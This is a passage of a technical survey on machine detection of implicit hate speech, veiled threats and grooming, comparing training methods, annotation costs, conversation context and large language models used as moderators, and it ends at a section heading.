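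An existing detector based on BERT raised an alert in all 69 grooming chats but had an F1 of only 0.09. Annotators judged that almost half of these alerts came at messages unrelated to grooming. The classifier seems to have been responding to something other than the harmful act, though its training had encouraged this, because every stretch of a grooming chat was labeled "grooming" even when the messages in it were innocent.

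An and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with a separate label for each message, which gave an F1 of 0.34. The same model with one label for the whole chat scored 0.002. They then trained the output layers further by reinforcement learning, rewarding the detector for an early alert at a risky message and penalizing it for an alert at a harmless one. This raised the F1 to 0.64.

The encoder stayed frozen during the reinforcement learning, so the embeddings must already have contained the information behind the last improvement. The output layers may have learned to recognise risky messages better, or they may just have begun to require stronger evidence for an alert, since the detector also raised its alerts somewhat later. Comparing the new detector with the earlier model set to a stricter alert threshold would help distinguish these possibilities.

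The scores also depend on the measure. When any alert in a grooming chat counts as correct, the detector's F1 is 0.71, and the version without reinforcement learning scores 0.78. High recall is easy by this measure because the grooming chats are long, averaging 2,050 messages in the test set compared with 36 for the others. A program that raised an alert at random on one message in 1,000 would flag about 87% of chats with 2,050 messages and only 3.5% of those with 36.

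Real platforms also have far more harmless chats than the test set. The published figures imply that the detector raised false alerts in about 56 of the 11,733 harmless chats, or 0.5%. At that rate, if one chat in 10,000 involved grooming, the detector would raise nearly 50 false alerts for every grooming chat it flagged.

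## Training on implied meaning

If classifiers rely on surface cues because their training data allow it, changing the data or the loss might help without a larger network. Researchers have mostly tried this on hate speech, where labelled examples are much easier to get than chats between offenders and children.

### Editing a text until its label changes

One remedy is to write a second version of a training text that keeps most of the words but reverses the label:

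- "Nice shop. It would be a shame if something happened to it." (threat)
- "Nice shop. It would be a shame if something happened to it, so do get that wiring looked at." (not a threat)

If the whole training set consists of such pairs, every shared word occurs equally often with both labels. Du and colleagues used local mutual information to find cues, and this measure is zero for the shared words because log(0.5/0.5) = 0. A classifier that uses only those words can't do better than chance.

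A classifier trained on edited posts can still learn the edits as surface cues. If most editors make hateful posts harmless by adding "not", then "not" becomes a cue for the harmless label, and the classifier may miss hateful posts that contain it. Editors therefore have to vary what they change.

Editing a hateful post to make it harmless while keeping the slur produces a cue-only example, which mainly helps reduce false alarms. Reducing missed threats takes act-only examples, which an editor can write by removing "burn" from an open threat while keeping it a threat, or by turning a compliment into a threat without adding a violent word. These edits are harder to make and harder for a second person to check.

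### Writing posts to fool the classifier

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) combined edited pairs with posts written to make a classifier fail. The researchers first fine-tuned RoBERTa on 11 existing datasets with about 469,000 entries. Twenty trained annotators then made up posts and saw immediately whether the classifier had mislabelled each one. The researchers retrained the classifier on these posts, and the annotators tried to write posts that the new version would mislabel.

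After four rounds, the dataset, DynaHate, had 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits of the other half. For example, annotators redirected an attack from a minority to "the local council", negated it, or quoted it to comment on it.

The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the fourth. Over the three rounds with labelled types of hate, 18% of threatening posts fooled it, compared with 46% of posts expressing "animosity", the researchers' term for implicit or subtle abuse. The animosity figure went from 40% to 54% to 45%, so it didn't fall overall, but the classifier may still have been improving, because the annotators were also getting better at fooling it. On a fixed set of fourth-round test posts, macro-averaged F1 rose from 60.9 for the first classifier to 76.0 for the last,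 but that score combines subtle and open posts.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95% over the four rounds, and the final classifier reached 93% on the harmless cases, compared with 48% for Perspective. This supports Röttger and colleagues' expectation that extra examples of negated and quoted hate would reduce false alarms. It is weaker evidence about missed indirect hate, which HateCheck hardly covers. The annotators had also worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to HateCheck's, as Vidgen and colleagues point out.

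Their classifier also picked up the habits of individual annotators. Its performance dropped substantially on posts by annotators whose work wasn't in the training data, so they took about half of each test set from such annotators.

### Pulling a post towards what it implies

Edited pairs change the training data but not the loss. Contrastive learning adds a second loss that pulls the embeddings of some pairs of texts together and pushes others apart. The simplest version for labelled data, supervised contrastive learning, pulls together all posts in a batch that have the same label, so it gives the encoder no information about what any particular post means.

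*Generalizable Implicit Hate Speech Detection Using Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Park and Han, 2022) presents ImpCon, a method that instead pulls each hateful post towards the implied statement that an annotator wrote for it. "Nice shop. It would be a shame if something happened to it" and "Lovely place you have here. Accidents do happen" share almost no words, but an annotator could write "Pay me or I will damage your shop" for both. Pulling both messages towards that sentence also brings them closer together. Harmless posts have no implied statement, so ImpCon pairs them with copies in which a program has replaced some words with synonyms.

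SharedCon, by Ahn, Kim and colleagues, does not use implied statements, which saves a lot of writing. It sorts posts with the same label into clusters of similar meaning, then trains the encoder to move the embeddings in each cluster closer together. However, the clusters depend on which posts the encoder already represents as similar. Nikolaev and Padó found that shared nouns dominate similarity in sentence encoders, so a cluster could contain posts that mention the same group of people but have little else in common.

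Other studies pair posts with different kinds of text. *ConPrompt* (Kim, Park and colleagues) pairs each machine-generated statement with the example statements in the prompt that produced it. *Unmasking the Hidden Meaning* (Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata, 2023) brings the embeddings of implicit and explicit hateful messages closer together, so an openly hateful message about the same group can partly take the place of an implied statement.

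The choice of texts to push away also matters. The most useful are again hard negatives, here posts with the opposite label that the encoder places close by. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, kept a queue of up to 2,048 recent posts. For each new post, they picked 16 to 64 posts with the opposite label, favouring those that were most similar to it and that the classifier was most likely to confuse with the new post's class.

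They trained BERT on the implicit hate corpus and tested it on three other datasets. Macro-averaged F1 rose from 57.1 to 62.8 on SBIC, a set of social media posts labelled for offensiveness and social bias. It rose from 53.7 to 57.8 on DynaHate and from 60.8 to 63.2 on ToxiGen. These gains required no implied statements.

### A triplet loss with implied statements

Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, combined implied statements with a careful choice of negatives. Their method, ImpSH, uses a triplet loss like one of those for Sentence-BERT, but measures distance as 1 minus cosine similarity. For each post, the loss is

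max(*d*₊ − *d*₋ + *α*, 0),

where *d*₊ is the distance from the post to its implied statement, *d*₋ is the distance to a post with the opposite label, and *α* is the margin (1 in the Sentence-BERT version).

Suppose the margin is 0.3, the implied statement is at distance 0.4, and the batch contains two harmless posts, at distances 0.5 and 0.9. The post at 0.9 gives a loss of max(0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3, 0) = 0, so it doesn't affect the model update. The post at 0.5 gives a loss of 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2. Training reduces this loss by pulling the implied statement closer, pushing the harmless post away, or both.

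ImpSH always picks the nearest opposite-label post that lies beyond the implied statement but within the margin, here between 0.4 and 0.7. It skips harmless posts that are closer than the implied statement, although the encoder confuses those most. Always choosing the hardest negative can make training unstable, and some very close "harmless" posts may be hateful posts that annotators mislabelled. With a single training run per rule, ImpSH's rule scored 62.5 on SBIC and 59.5 on DynaHate, compared with 58.4 and 56.5 for always taking the hardest negative.

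The full training loss is cross-entropy plus a quarter of the triplet loss. Muhamad and Sari compared ImpSH with four other objectives, using BERT and HateBERT. They also tested AugSH, which has the same triplet loss but pairs every post with a synonym-replaced copy, so it uses no implied statements. The scores are macro-F1 percentages, averaged over four training runs. The first table shows results for classifiers trained on the implicit hate corpus (IHC).

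| Objective | BERT: IHC | BERT: SBIC | BERT: DynaHate | HateBERT: IHC | HateBERT: SBIC | HateBERT: DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 77.7 | 56.9 | 53.3 | 76.5 | 58.8 | 54.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.7 | 59.8 | 52.2 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 52.7 |
| ImpCon | 78.0 | 60.8 | 57.9 | 77.4 | 63.9 | 59.5 |
| SharedCon | 78.4 | 65.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 63.5 | 57.7 |
| AugSH | 77.8 | 59.2 | 54.8 | 77.2 | 58.2 | 54.8 |
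| ImpSH | 78.3 | 61.4 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 65.0 | 60.8 |

The second is for classifiers trained on SBIC.

| Objective | BERT: SBIC | BERT: IHC | BERT: DynaHate | HateBERT: SBIC | HateBERT: IHC | HateBERT: DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 83.7 | 59.7 | 60.3 | 84.1 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| Supervised contrastive | 83.7 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 84.3 | 59.5 | 59.3 |
| ImpCon | 83.8 | 61.4 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
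| SharedCon | 83.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 84.5 | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| AugSH | 82.3 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| ImpSH | 84.1 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 84.4 | 60.6 | 60.4 |

Ordinary BERT trained on the implicit hate corpus drops from 77.7 on its own test set to 56.9 and 53.3 on the other two, where random guessing would score about 50. Part of the drop comes from different definitions of hate, since this version of the implicit hate corpus includes only implicit hate, while SBIC and DynaHate also include open abuse.

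ImpSH improves the two cross-dataset scores to 61.4 and 59.2, but both are still far below 77.7. In-domain scores vary by at most 1.8 points across objectives for any one encoder and training set, so a developer who looked only at those scores would see almost no reason to prefer one objective over another.

### What the implied statements contribute

Comparing ImpSH with AugSH gives a first estimate of how much implied statements help. Across the eight cross-dataset scores in the two tables, cross-entropy alone averages 57.9, AugSH 58.3 and ImpSH 61.4. The triplet loss by itself therefore adds less than half a point, and replacing synonym copies with implied statements adds about three more. The benefit is 6 to 7 points for HateBERT trained on the implicit hate corpus, but close to zero when it is trained on SBIC.

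But SharedCon averages 61.1 without implied statements. Its 0.3-point gap from ImpSH is too small to mean much, because ImpSH's scores varied between training runs. With HateBERT trained on SBIC, for example, they ranged from 58.4 to 62.8 on the implicit hate corpus. Muhamad and Sari criticise SharedCon's clustering as volatile, and ImpSH beats SharedCon in five of the eight comparisons, but SharedCon has the highest single score, 65.2. Kim, Jin and colleagues also got mixed results when they added implied statements to their hard-negative method. The average over four test sets fell from 65.6 to 64.9 with BERT and rose from 63.3 to 64.7 with RoBERTa.

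Training on implied statements works much better than training on copies of posts with words replaced by synonyms, but other methods get a similar benefit with fewer resources. The synonym copies are also a weak comparison because replacing words can change whether a post is hateful. For that reason, Kim, Jin and colleagues avoided word replacement in their main method and instead used two slightly different embeddings of the same text.

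A stricter control would pair each post with an implied statement written for a different post about the same group. If training on these pairs worked equally well, the encoder would be learning which groups are targets rather than what each post conveys.

Better detection of open hate could also explain ImpSH's gains. An implied statement is usually an openly hateful sentence, so pulling subtle posts towards implied statements also pulls openly hateful sentences towards the region that the classifier labels hateful. SBIC and DynaHate contain a lot of open hate, which the training set lacked, so scores on them could rise even if the classifier caught no more indirect posts than before. Separate scores for implicit and explicit test posts would settle this, but Muhamad and Sari report only combined scores.

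The examples of remaining errors suggest that surface cues still matter. In a check of which posts the trained encoder placed closest together, a post attacking immigrants was close to one condemning such slurs, and a remark about actual rats was close to a post that used the word for people. These are a few chosen cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Tighter clusters don't reliably mean better classification either. With HateBERT trained on the implicit hate corpus, SharedCon placed DynaHate posts of the same class closer together than ImpSH did, but its F1 on DynaHate was three points lower.

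It is also unclear whether ImpSH improves the embeddings or only the output layer's use of them. Izmailov and colleagues found that several methods for reducing reliance on cues mostly did the latter. Someone could apply their test here by freezing the ImpSH encoder and an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, training a new output layer on each with the same balanced data, and checking whether ImpSH still did better.

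### Training on sarcasm first

Reusing labels from a related task takes less work. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, reasoned that people say one thing and mean another in both sarcasm and implicit hate, so learning to detect sarcasm might help a model detect hate. They put recurrent layers on a frozen BERT encoder and trained them on 104,161 Reddit comments labelled for sarcasm, then on the implicit hate corpus, then on ETHOS, a set of 998 comments labelled for hate.

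On ETHOS, recall rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and F1 from 0.76 to 0.82. These gains may have little to do with sarcasm. According to the paper's count of training data, the comparison model was trained only on ETHOS, while the higher-scoring model was also trained on 21,480 tweets from the implicit hate corpus. Those tweets alone might account for the gains.

The comparison on the implicit hate corpus itself is fairer, but its results for implicit posts are less encouraging. Precision rose from 0.504 to 0.592, but recall fell from 0.729 to 0.661. For every 1,000 implicit posts, the classifier caught 661 instead of 729 and raised about 456 false alarms instead of about 717. The paper reports an unchanged F1 of 0.596, but the new precision and recall imply about 0.62.

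Sarcasm training made the classifier miss more implicit hate. The classifier seems mainly to have become less likely to flag posts in general. The chance that it scored a random implicitly hateful post above a random harmless one barely changed, from 0.694 to 0.699, so a developer could probably have got much the same result by raising the flagging threshold.

This may be because the encoder was frozen, which left the embeddings unchanged. The two tasks also differ in that sarcastic speakers don't mean what they literally say, while people making veiled threats often do.

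### Training on speech-act labels

The most direct way to train a classifier to recognise what a speaker is doing is to label the speech acts themselves. In *Automated Speech Act Classification in Offensive German Language Tweets*, Plakidis, Leitner and Rehm (2025) fine-tuned several models on 1,959 sentences and other segments from 600 German tweets. The labels follow Searle's broad classes, such as assertives (stating how things are), directives (trying to get someone to do something), expressives (showing a feeling) and commissives (committing oneself to something, including threats).

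The best classifier's macro-averaged F1 was 68.7. It scored highest on directives, at 91.5, but this is little evidence of how well it recognises indirect requests. Of the 633 directives, 375 just address another user, usually with an @ sign and a name, and 163 are labelled "request", a class made up mostly of questions. Plakidis and colleagues note that a question mark is probably the best indicator of that class.

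The classifier had more trouble when the form of a sentence didn't match its purpose. It labelled "We live in a madhouse" as an assertive, although the annotators had judged it an expression of feeling. People found this distinction difficult too. Two annotators labelling the broad classes reached a kappa of 0.69.

These labels can't yet train a threat detector, because only six of the 1,959 segments are threats. In a first experiment on 600 tweets, adding speech-act information to a classifier for offensive tweets lowered its F1 from 68.0 to 65.3. The sample is too small for this to be strong evidence against the idea.

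More labels of the same kind might not help. Annotators would have to label each sentence's purpose rather than its literal form, and the dataset would need many examples where the two don't match, such as requests without question marks and questions that aren't requests.

### Better transfer without less reliance on cues

A classifier can get a high cross-dataset score by relying on surface cues, although researchers often treat a higher score as a sign that it relies on them less. Suppose two datasets each have 100 hateful posts, 80 of which name a minority group, and 100 harmless posts, 40 of which do. A program that flags every post naming a group, with no understanding of what the post means, correctly flags 80 hateful posts and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones in each dataset. Its macro-averaged F1 is 0.70, so it performs equally well on both and scores higher than every cross-dataset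 result in the two tables above.

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik et al., 2023) found that transfer and reliance on cues can also change independently in trained models. It studied question answering, where a model has to find the answer in a passage. One cue is distance, because the answer is often close to words from the question. The study measured reliance on a cue by splitting the test questions into those where the cue helps and those where it doesn't, then comparing the model's scores on the two groups.

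One training method made the model less confident on examples that can be solved using the cue alone. When applied to the distance cue, this method raised the average F1 on three other datasets by 2.8 points, but reliance on the cue also grew by 1.1 points. Another method reduced reliance on cues the most on average, but lowered scores on the other datasets by 5.3 points. A likely reason is that question-answering datasets share cues, which Mikula and colleagues also found.

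Hate-speech datasets could easily share cues in the same way, since the implicit hate corpus, SBIC and DynaHate all contain many posts about the same minorities. ImpSH's and SharedCon's better transfer is therefore consistent with less reliance on cues, but doesn't establish it. The missing test is to measure, before and after the new training, recall on hateful posts with and without a particular cue, such as the name of a group, and false alarms on harmless posts with and without it.

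Data that people write to fool a model did better by this more direct standard. Of the models that Mikula and colleagues tested after training on other datasets, only the one trained on questions that annotators had written to defeat an earlier model relied less on every cue whose effect exceeded the natural difference in difficulty for people. This result supports the approach behind DynaHate, at least by analogy. Mikula and colleagues also cite evidence that such data can lower performance on ordinary datasets and introduce new biases.

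### The cost of writing down a meaning

Implied statements cost more to collect than labels because someone has to write a sentence for each post instead of choosing a category. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) count avoiding this cost as an advantage of SharedCon. The wages may be manageable. At two minutes each, writing statements for the 5,460 implicit posts in the version of the corpus that Muhamad and Sari used would take 182 hours. At the £16 an hour that Vidgen and colleagues paid, the wages would be about £2,900, excluding the cost of training annotators, checking their work and supporting them while they spend their days writing out hateful messages.

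Subjectivity is a harder problem to solve. Grice observed that an implicature can be indefinite, but a triplet loss with one implied statement per post doesn't account for this. One annotator might read the shop message as "Pay me or I will damage your shop", and another as "Other people will damage your shop unless you pay me to protect it". Both readings are reasonable, but training moves the message's embedding towards whichever one is in the dataset.

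Even judging whether a subtle post is hateful is difficult. In DynaHate's second round, the annotators' agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.55 and 0.52 in the next two rounds, as the annotators drew on real hateful posts and wrote subtler ones.

An annotator also can't write a meaning they don't recognise. In Gunturi and colleagues' study, two participants took the question about Black people and sports as praise. If one of them prepared the training data, that post would get no implied statement, so ImpSH would treat it as harmless and push the embeddings of hateful posts away from it. Asking several people to write a statement for each post would catch some of these cases but would multiply the cost of annotation.

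## Adding conversation context and using larger models

A classifier given only the text cannot determine whether the shop message came from a worried neighbour or from the man who wanted protection money, even with better training data or a larger network. Earlier messages or facts about the sender might help, but experiments that added them have mostly found small gains or none.

### Two early experiments

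Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, first tested whether people need context to recognize toxicity. Two groups of crowdworkers judged the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the parent comment (the one it replied to). The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were judged toxic only with context and four only without it.

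Pavlopoulos and colleagues describe this as a small part of the data, but toxic comments were also rare. Annotators who saw the context judged only 16 comments toxic, and the nine make up more than half of those. Some of the nine may just reflect ordinary disagreement between two small groups of annotators. Even so, a classifier without context could miss a large share of toxic comments while making few errors overall.

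They then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half judged with context and half without, and trained several classifiers. BERT trained on the labels made with context ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 73.5% of the time, whether or not it received the parent comment. Google's Perspective scored 79.3% without the parent comment and 81.9% with it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

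This experiment could have detected only a large benefit from context. Just 151 of the 10,000 comments judged in context were toxic, which left about 90 for training and 30 for testing. About 90 examples is very little data for learning how context makes a harmless-looking reply toxic.

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets twice, once with the preceding tweets and once without. Context lowered the share of tweets labelled abusive from 18% to 10%, often because it showed that friends were joking. It also lowered the correlation between swearing and the abusive label from 0.77 to 0.39. Annotators who see isolated messages therefore seem to rely on surface cues, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

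BERT's macro-averaged F1 was 0.89 on the labels made without context and 0.77 on the labels made with context, even though it also received the preceding tweet in the second case. Its recall on abusive tweets fell from 0.87 to 0.52. Because the labels changed along with the input, these drops don't show that context harmed the classifier. Menini and colleagues didn't test BERT on the new labels without the preceding tweets, which would show whether context helped.

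### Why the parent comment adds so little

Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) made that comparison with newer encoders in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*. They collected 7,388 English and Danish comments, each with the comment it replied to (its parent), and fine-tuned four encoders with and without the parent. The table gives the F1 for hateful replies and the average F1 for judging whether a reply agreed with its parent.

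| Encoder | Hateful: reply only | Hateful: with parent | Agreement: reply only | Agreement: with parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 63 | 62 | 70 | 72 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 65 | 67 | 71 | 72 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa | 58 | 53 | 69 | 67 |
| mmBERT | 55 | 37 | 66 | 68 |

The best encoder's average score across all the tasks rose from 81.6 to 82.0. On hateful replies, one encoder gained two points, while the other three lost between one and eighteen points.

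Adding the parent raised the agreement scores by only one or two points for three encoders and lowered them by two for the fourth. The common explanation that few labels depend on context can't account for this, because whether a reply agrees with its parent always depends on the parent. The encoders probably inferred agreement from the reply's wording, such as "exactly" or "nonsense", and hardly learned to compare the two texts. The roughly 5,900 training pairs gave them limited opportunity to learn that comparison. The labels were also inconsistent, with annotators' agreement beyond chance only about 0.5 for both tasks on the English tweets.

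Adding context also can't raise a classifier's score if the annotators labelled the messages without seeing it. If they labelled every copy of "I know where you live" harmless, a classifier that used an earlier quarrel to identify a real threat would be marked wrong.

Even useful context can swamp the message when an encoder pools both into one embedding. Take a 17-token post with 78 tokens of context. Under mean pooling, the embedding is

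*u* = (17*p* + 78*c*)/95,

where *p* is the mean of the post's token vectors and *c* is the mean of the context's. The post's own tokens make up only 18% of the average. The layers before pooling let the two texts exchange information, so this isn't an exact measure of influence, but it shows why a short threat could get lost in a long conversation.

*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) found that a BERT toxicity classifier did substantially better on single private messages than on whole conversations. The paper suggests one reason is that the classifier had learned mostly from short texts. A large language model that used the conversation did better than the conventional classifiers, but this comparison changed both the model and the input, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of context.

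Some experiments have found larger gains. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) cites a 2017 study in which adding usernames and article titles raised F1 by five points. Usernames are risky to include because if a few accounts write most of the hateful comments, as in Waseem and Hovy's tweets, a classifier can learn to recognize those accounts instead of hateful speech. Brook and Markov also cite a 2023 study in which article titles and earlier comments added two points to hate detection and six to more detailed classification.

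### Background from a language model

Most datasets contain no surrounding conversation, so Brook and Markov had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large language model from Google that is now several generations old, write background information explaining each post's references and possible implied meanings. They trained and tested their classifier, a small network on top of Sentence-BERT embeddings, on the implicit hate corpus. The 17 and 78 tokens in the pooling example are the average lengths of the posts and background texts.

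| Method | Macro-averaged F1, hate or not |
|---|---|
| Post only | 0.72 |
| Background appended to the post, one embedding | 0.73 |
| Background and post in separate embeddings | 0.75 |
| Post rewritten to include the background | 0.71 |
| Post plus word vectors from a knowledge base | 0.74 |
| Gemini classifies the post directly | 0.70 |

Separate embeddings worked best, as the dilution argument predicts, because the classifier still had an embedding of the post alone. But the older method of adding word vectors from a knowledge base scored within a point of that, so most of the gain didn't require a language model.

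Gemini was given only the post, so its background couldn't include who the sender was or what had happened earlier. The background could explain a reference that Sentence-BERT's embedding failed to capture, but it couldn't show whether the sender was the neighbour or the extortionist. The gain is therefore evidence about information missing from the embedding rather than from the input.

The background also caused new errors. The classifier missed 158 hateful posts it had caught without the background, and it flagged 187 harmless posts it had previously passed. One of the harmless posts warned about what joining a far-right group does to people. Gemini's background linked the group to hateful ideas, and the classifier apparently responded to the topic.

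### Replies that call a comment hateful

A reply can supply context that nobody else has. If the shop owner answers "Are you threatening me?", the reply is evidence, from someone who knows the sender, that the message may be a threat. In *Analyzing the language of rejection*, Perez, Song and Hong (2025) tested whether a classifier could recognise replies that flag a comment as harmful. They collected 1,050 hateful Reddit comments, each with a reply, and labelled whether the reply did this.

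BERT classified 81% of the replies correctly from the reply text alone. DistilBERT did equally well when given both the reply and the comment, and three other encoders scored between 78% and 80%. The test set had only about 210 replies, so these differences amount to a few replies. Flagging replies contained more words of anger, fear and disgust, so part of the task may be recognising an angry tone.

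The study shows that a classifier can often recognise an objection. Because all the original comments were already known to be hateful, it doesn't show whether objections help a classifier find implicit hate, which Perez and colleagues leave to future work. Replies would probably help least with grooming, because a child who doesn't recognise what an adult is doing has no reason to object.

### Large language models as moderators

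A large language model can classify a message from written instructions, without fine-tuning. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several models could identify harmful YouTube videos from their titles. The models outperformed Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, and a few labelled examples in the prompt improved them further. However, "harmful" included clickbait, which Perspective wasn't designed to detect. The correct labels came from a majority vote among crowdworkers, experts and language models, which may have favoured the models being tested.

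*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) found that open models with about eight billion weights could match classifiers fine-tuned for toxicity, spam or sentiment. With 128 examples in its prompt, Llama-3-8B reached an F1 of 97.1 on toxic comments. On a combined test of all three tasks, its F1 fell from 88.7 on standard datasets to 79.5 on posts from the social network Mastodon. Using Mastodon posts as the examples and adding a reason for each label raised it to 87.5. Even without fine-tuning, then, a model can depend on examples that resemble the messages it will classify.

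These tests contain a lot of open abuse. On the implicit hate corpus, Gemini scored 0.70, slightly below the 0.72 of the classifier built on Sentence-BERT embeddings. At naming the type of implicit hate, Gemini scored only 0.26, while the classifier scored 0.51. But the smaller classifier had trained on thousands of posts from the same corpus and could learn how its annotators used the labels, while Gemini had only the label names.

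Cross-dataset scores make a fairer comparison. BERT classifiers trained on SBIC scored about 60 on the implicit hate corpus in experiments by Kim and colleagues, and ImpSH and SharedCon raised this to about 62. Gemini scored higher, at 70, without any training on hate-speech labels, although the studies used somewhat different versions of the corpus.

### Following the criterion or reacting to the wording

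Moderators need to know whether a language model applies the rule in its instructions or flags whatever looks unpleasant. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models on the same texts under three separate rules, which covered offensive wording, the writer's harmful intention, and usable instructions for causing harm. The table shows recall in per cent on news comments and on messages to chatbots.

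| Model | Wording, news comments | Intention, news comments | Intention, chatbot messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94 | 33 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92 | 62 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 52 | 87 |

All four models caught most offensive wording in the news comments, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 missed at least two thirds of the comments labelled as harmful in intention. Recall on intention was higher, between 80% and 90%, on a dataset that OpenAI built for testing moderation.

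Under the rule about wording, the models also often flagged mild, joking or quoted language that the rule excluded, and their accuracy on the news comments was only 57% to 63%. When the rules about intention and instructions required different answers for the same chatbot message, the models got both answers right in only 6% to 17% of cases.

The labels treated as correct are uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and fixed thresholds turned the scores into labels. In a check of 200 texts, the majority vote of five human annotators matched 84% of the intention labels. Labeling errors can distort measured recall when harmful intention is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are truly hostile, and the method labels all of these correctly but also labels 50 harmless ones hostile. A moderator who flagged only the truly hostile comments would then have a measured recall of 50%.

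In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Yue and Vance tested whether "you" and similar words act as a surface cue, using 1.25 million news comments labeled by crowd raters. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of those with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. The model labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

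All seven language models in the study over-flagged such comments, including the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Lowering the number of flags to match the crowd's didn't remove the bias. Showing Haiku the parent comment didn't remove it either, and it strengthened Haiku's tendency to report more toxicity deeper in a thread, where people address each other more often.

This bias could make a model look better at detecting veiled threats than it is. A model might flag "I know where you live" because it contains "you", and so also flag the same sentence from a friend offering a lift home. It might also wrongly flag replies that object to hate, since Perez and colleagues found more second-person pronouns in them than in other replies.

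### Indirect requests remain a separate test

A moderation score doesn't measure how well a model interprets indirect requests. An example from Zhang, Peng and Loftin shows why such requests are difficult to label: "If I want to avoid piracy websites, which specific sites should I avoid most?" The question could be sincere or a roundabout request for a list of piracy sites. The method labelled it harmless under both the intention rule and the instructions rule. Llama also labelled the intention harmless, but wrongly flagged the question as containing instructions. These labels don't show whether either system detected the possible request.

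*They Infer What You Meant* found that probes could detect some unstated purposes in language models' internal vectors. A model could therefore represent a request without using that information in its moderation decision. To test this, researchers would need the same question in situations that give it different purposes, and differently worded questions with the same purpose. A model that flags every question about piracy, for example, would wrongly flag the sincere ones. Researchers could then compare a probe's answers with the model's own.

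### Cost and speed

Larger models need more computation. A standard network uses nearly all its weights for each token it reads, so the ratio of weights roughly estimates the increase. Llama-3-8B has about 73 times as many weights as the smaller BERT, and Llama-3.1-70B about 640 times as many. Examples in the prompt add more computation, though a server can store and reuse the computation for a part of the prompt that never changes. Speed also depends on the hardware and on how much text the model writes before it answers.

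Adding conversation context further multiplies the computation. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) divided chats from the gaming platform into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines and labelled them with a language model with 120 billion weights. It used blocks because the same message can be harmless or part of grooming depending on the lines around it. Reading each block once takes fairly little computation, but a warning may come up to 50 lines late, and a block boundary can split an important exchange. Rereading the latest 50 lines after every new message would avoid both problems, but the model would process each line about 50 times.

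Dencker and colleagues still favour small encoders that run on ordinary machines for monitoring large amounts of text. Their encoders substantially outperformed Jev, especially in Danish. Jev is designed for fast text classification, but the encoders had the advantage of being fine-tuned on the same kind of data as the test.

### Instructions for embeddings

One compromise is an instruction-following embedding model. It receives a short instruction with each text, such as "Represent what the sender wants the recipient to do", and produces an embedding suited to that purpose. Changing the instruction can change the embedding of the same message because the network combines information from the instruction's tokens and the message's tokens.

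Instructing an embedding model to represent the sender's purpose takes less compute than having a model write out its reasoning, and a simple output layer can still classify the embedding. But the instruction works only if the model has learned to follow it, and it may change little if training mostly rewarded matching topics. A developer could check by training the same kind of probe for veiled threats on embeddings made with a topic instruction and on embeddings made with a purpose instruction, then comparing their accuracy. Embeddings built on large language models did well on some of Sun and colleagues' tests of implied meaning, but those results don't show how much the instruction contributed.

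### Training a small encoder on a large model's labels

Another compromise is distillation, in which a large model labels many messages once and a small encoder learns to reproduce those labels. The large model then doesn't have to read every new message. If it recognises veiled threats, its labels can also add examples that most training sets lack, in which a message makes a threat without using threatening words.

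A small encoder trained on a large model's labels also learns the large model's mistakes. If Haiku labelled the training messages, the word "you" would help predict its labels, and the encoder could come to rely on it. Testing on more of Haiku's labels wouldn't reveal the problem, so the test set needs human labels.

*DeTox-Fed* (2026), a study of conversations on decentralised social networks, shows how a labelling method can miss indirect harm. In one set-up, the classifier Detoxify scored each post separately, and a formula then labelled a conversation toxic if its first post was toxic or if enough of its posts were. A conversation whose posts each looked harmless would be labelled harmless, even if together they amounted to a threat. The study also used a GPT model to label whole conversations, which avoids this problem.

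Distillation can't replace missing context either. If the large model labels whole conversations but the small encoder receives only single messages, the encoder is still subject to the text-only error limit.

### A cheap filter before an expensive model

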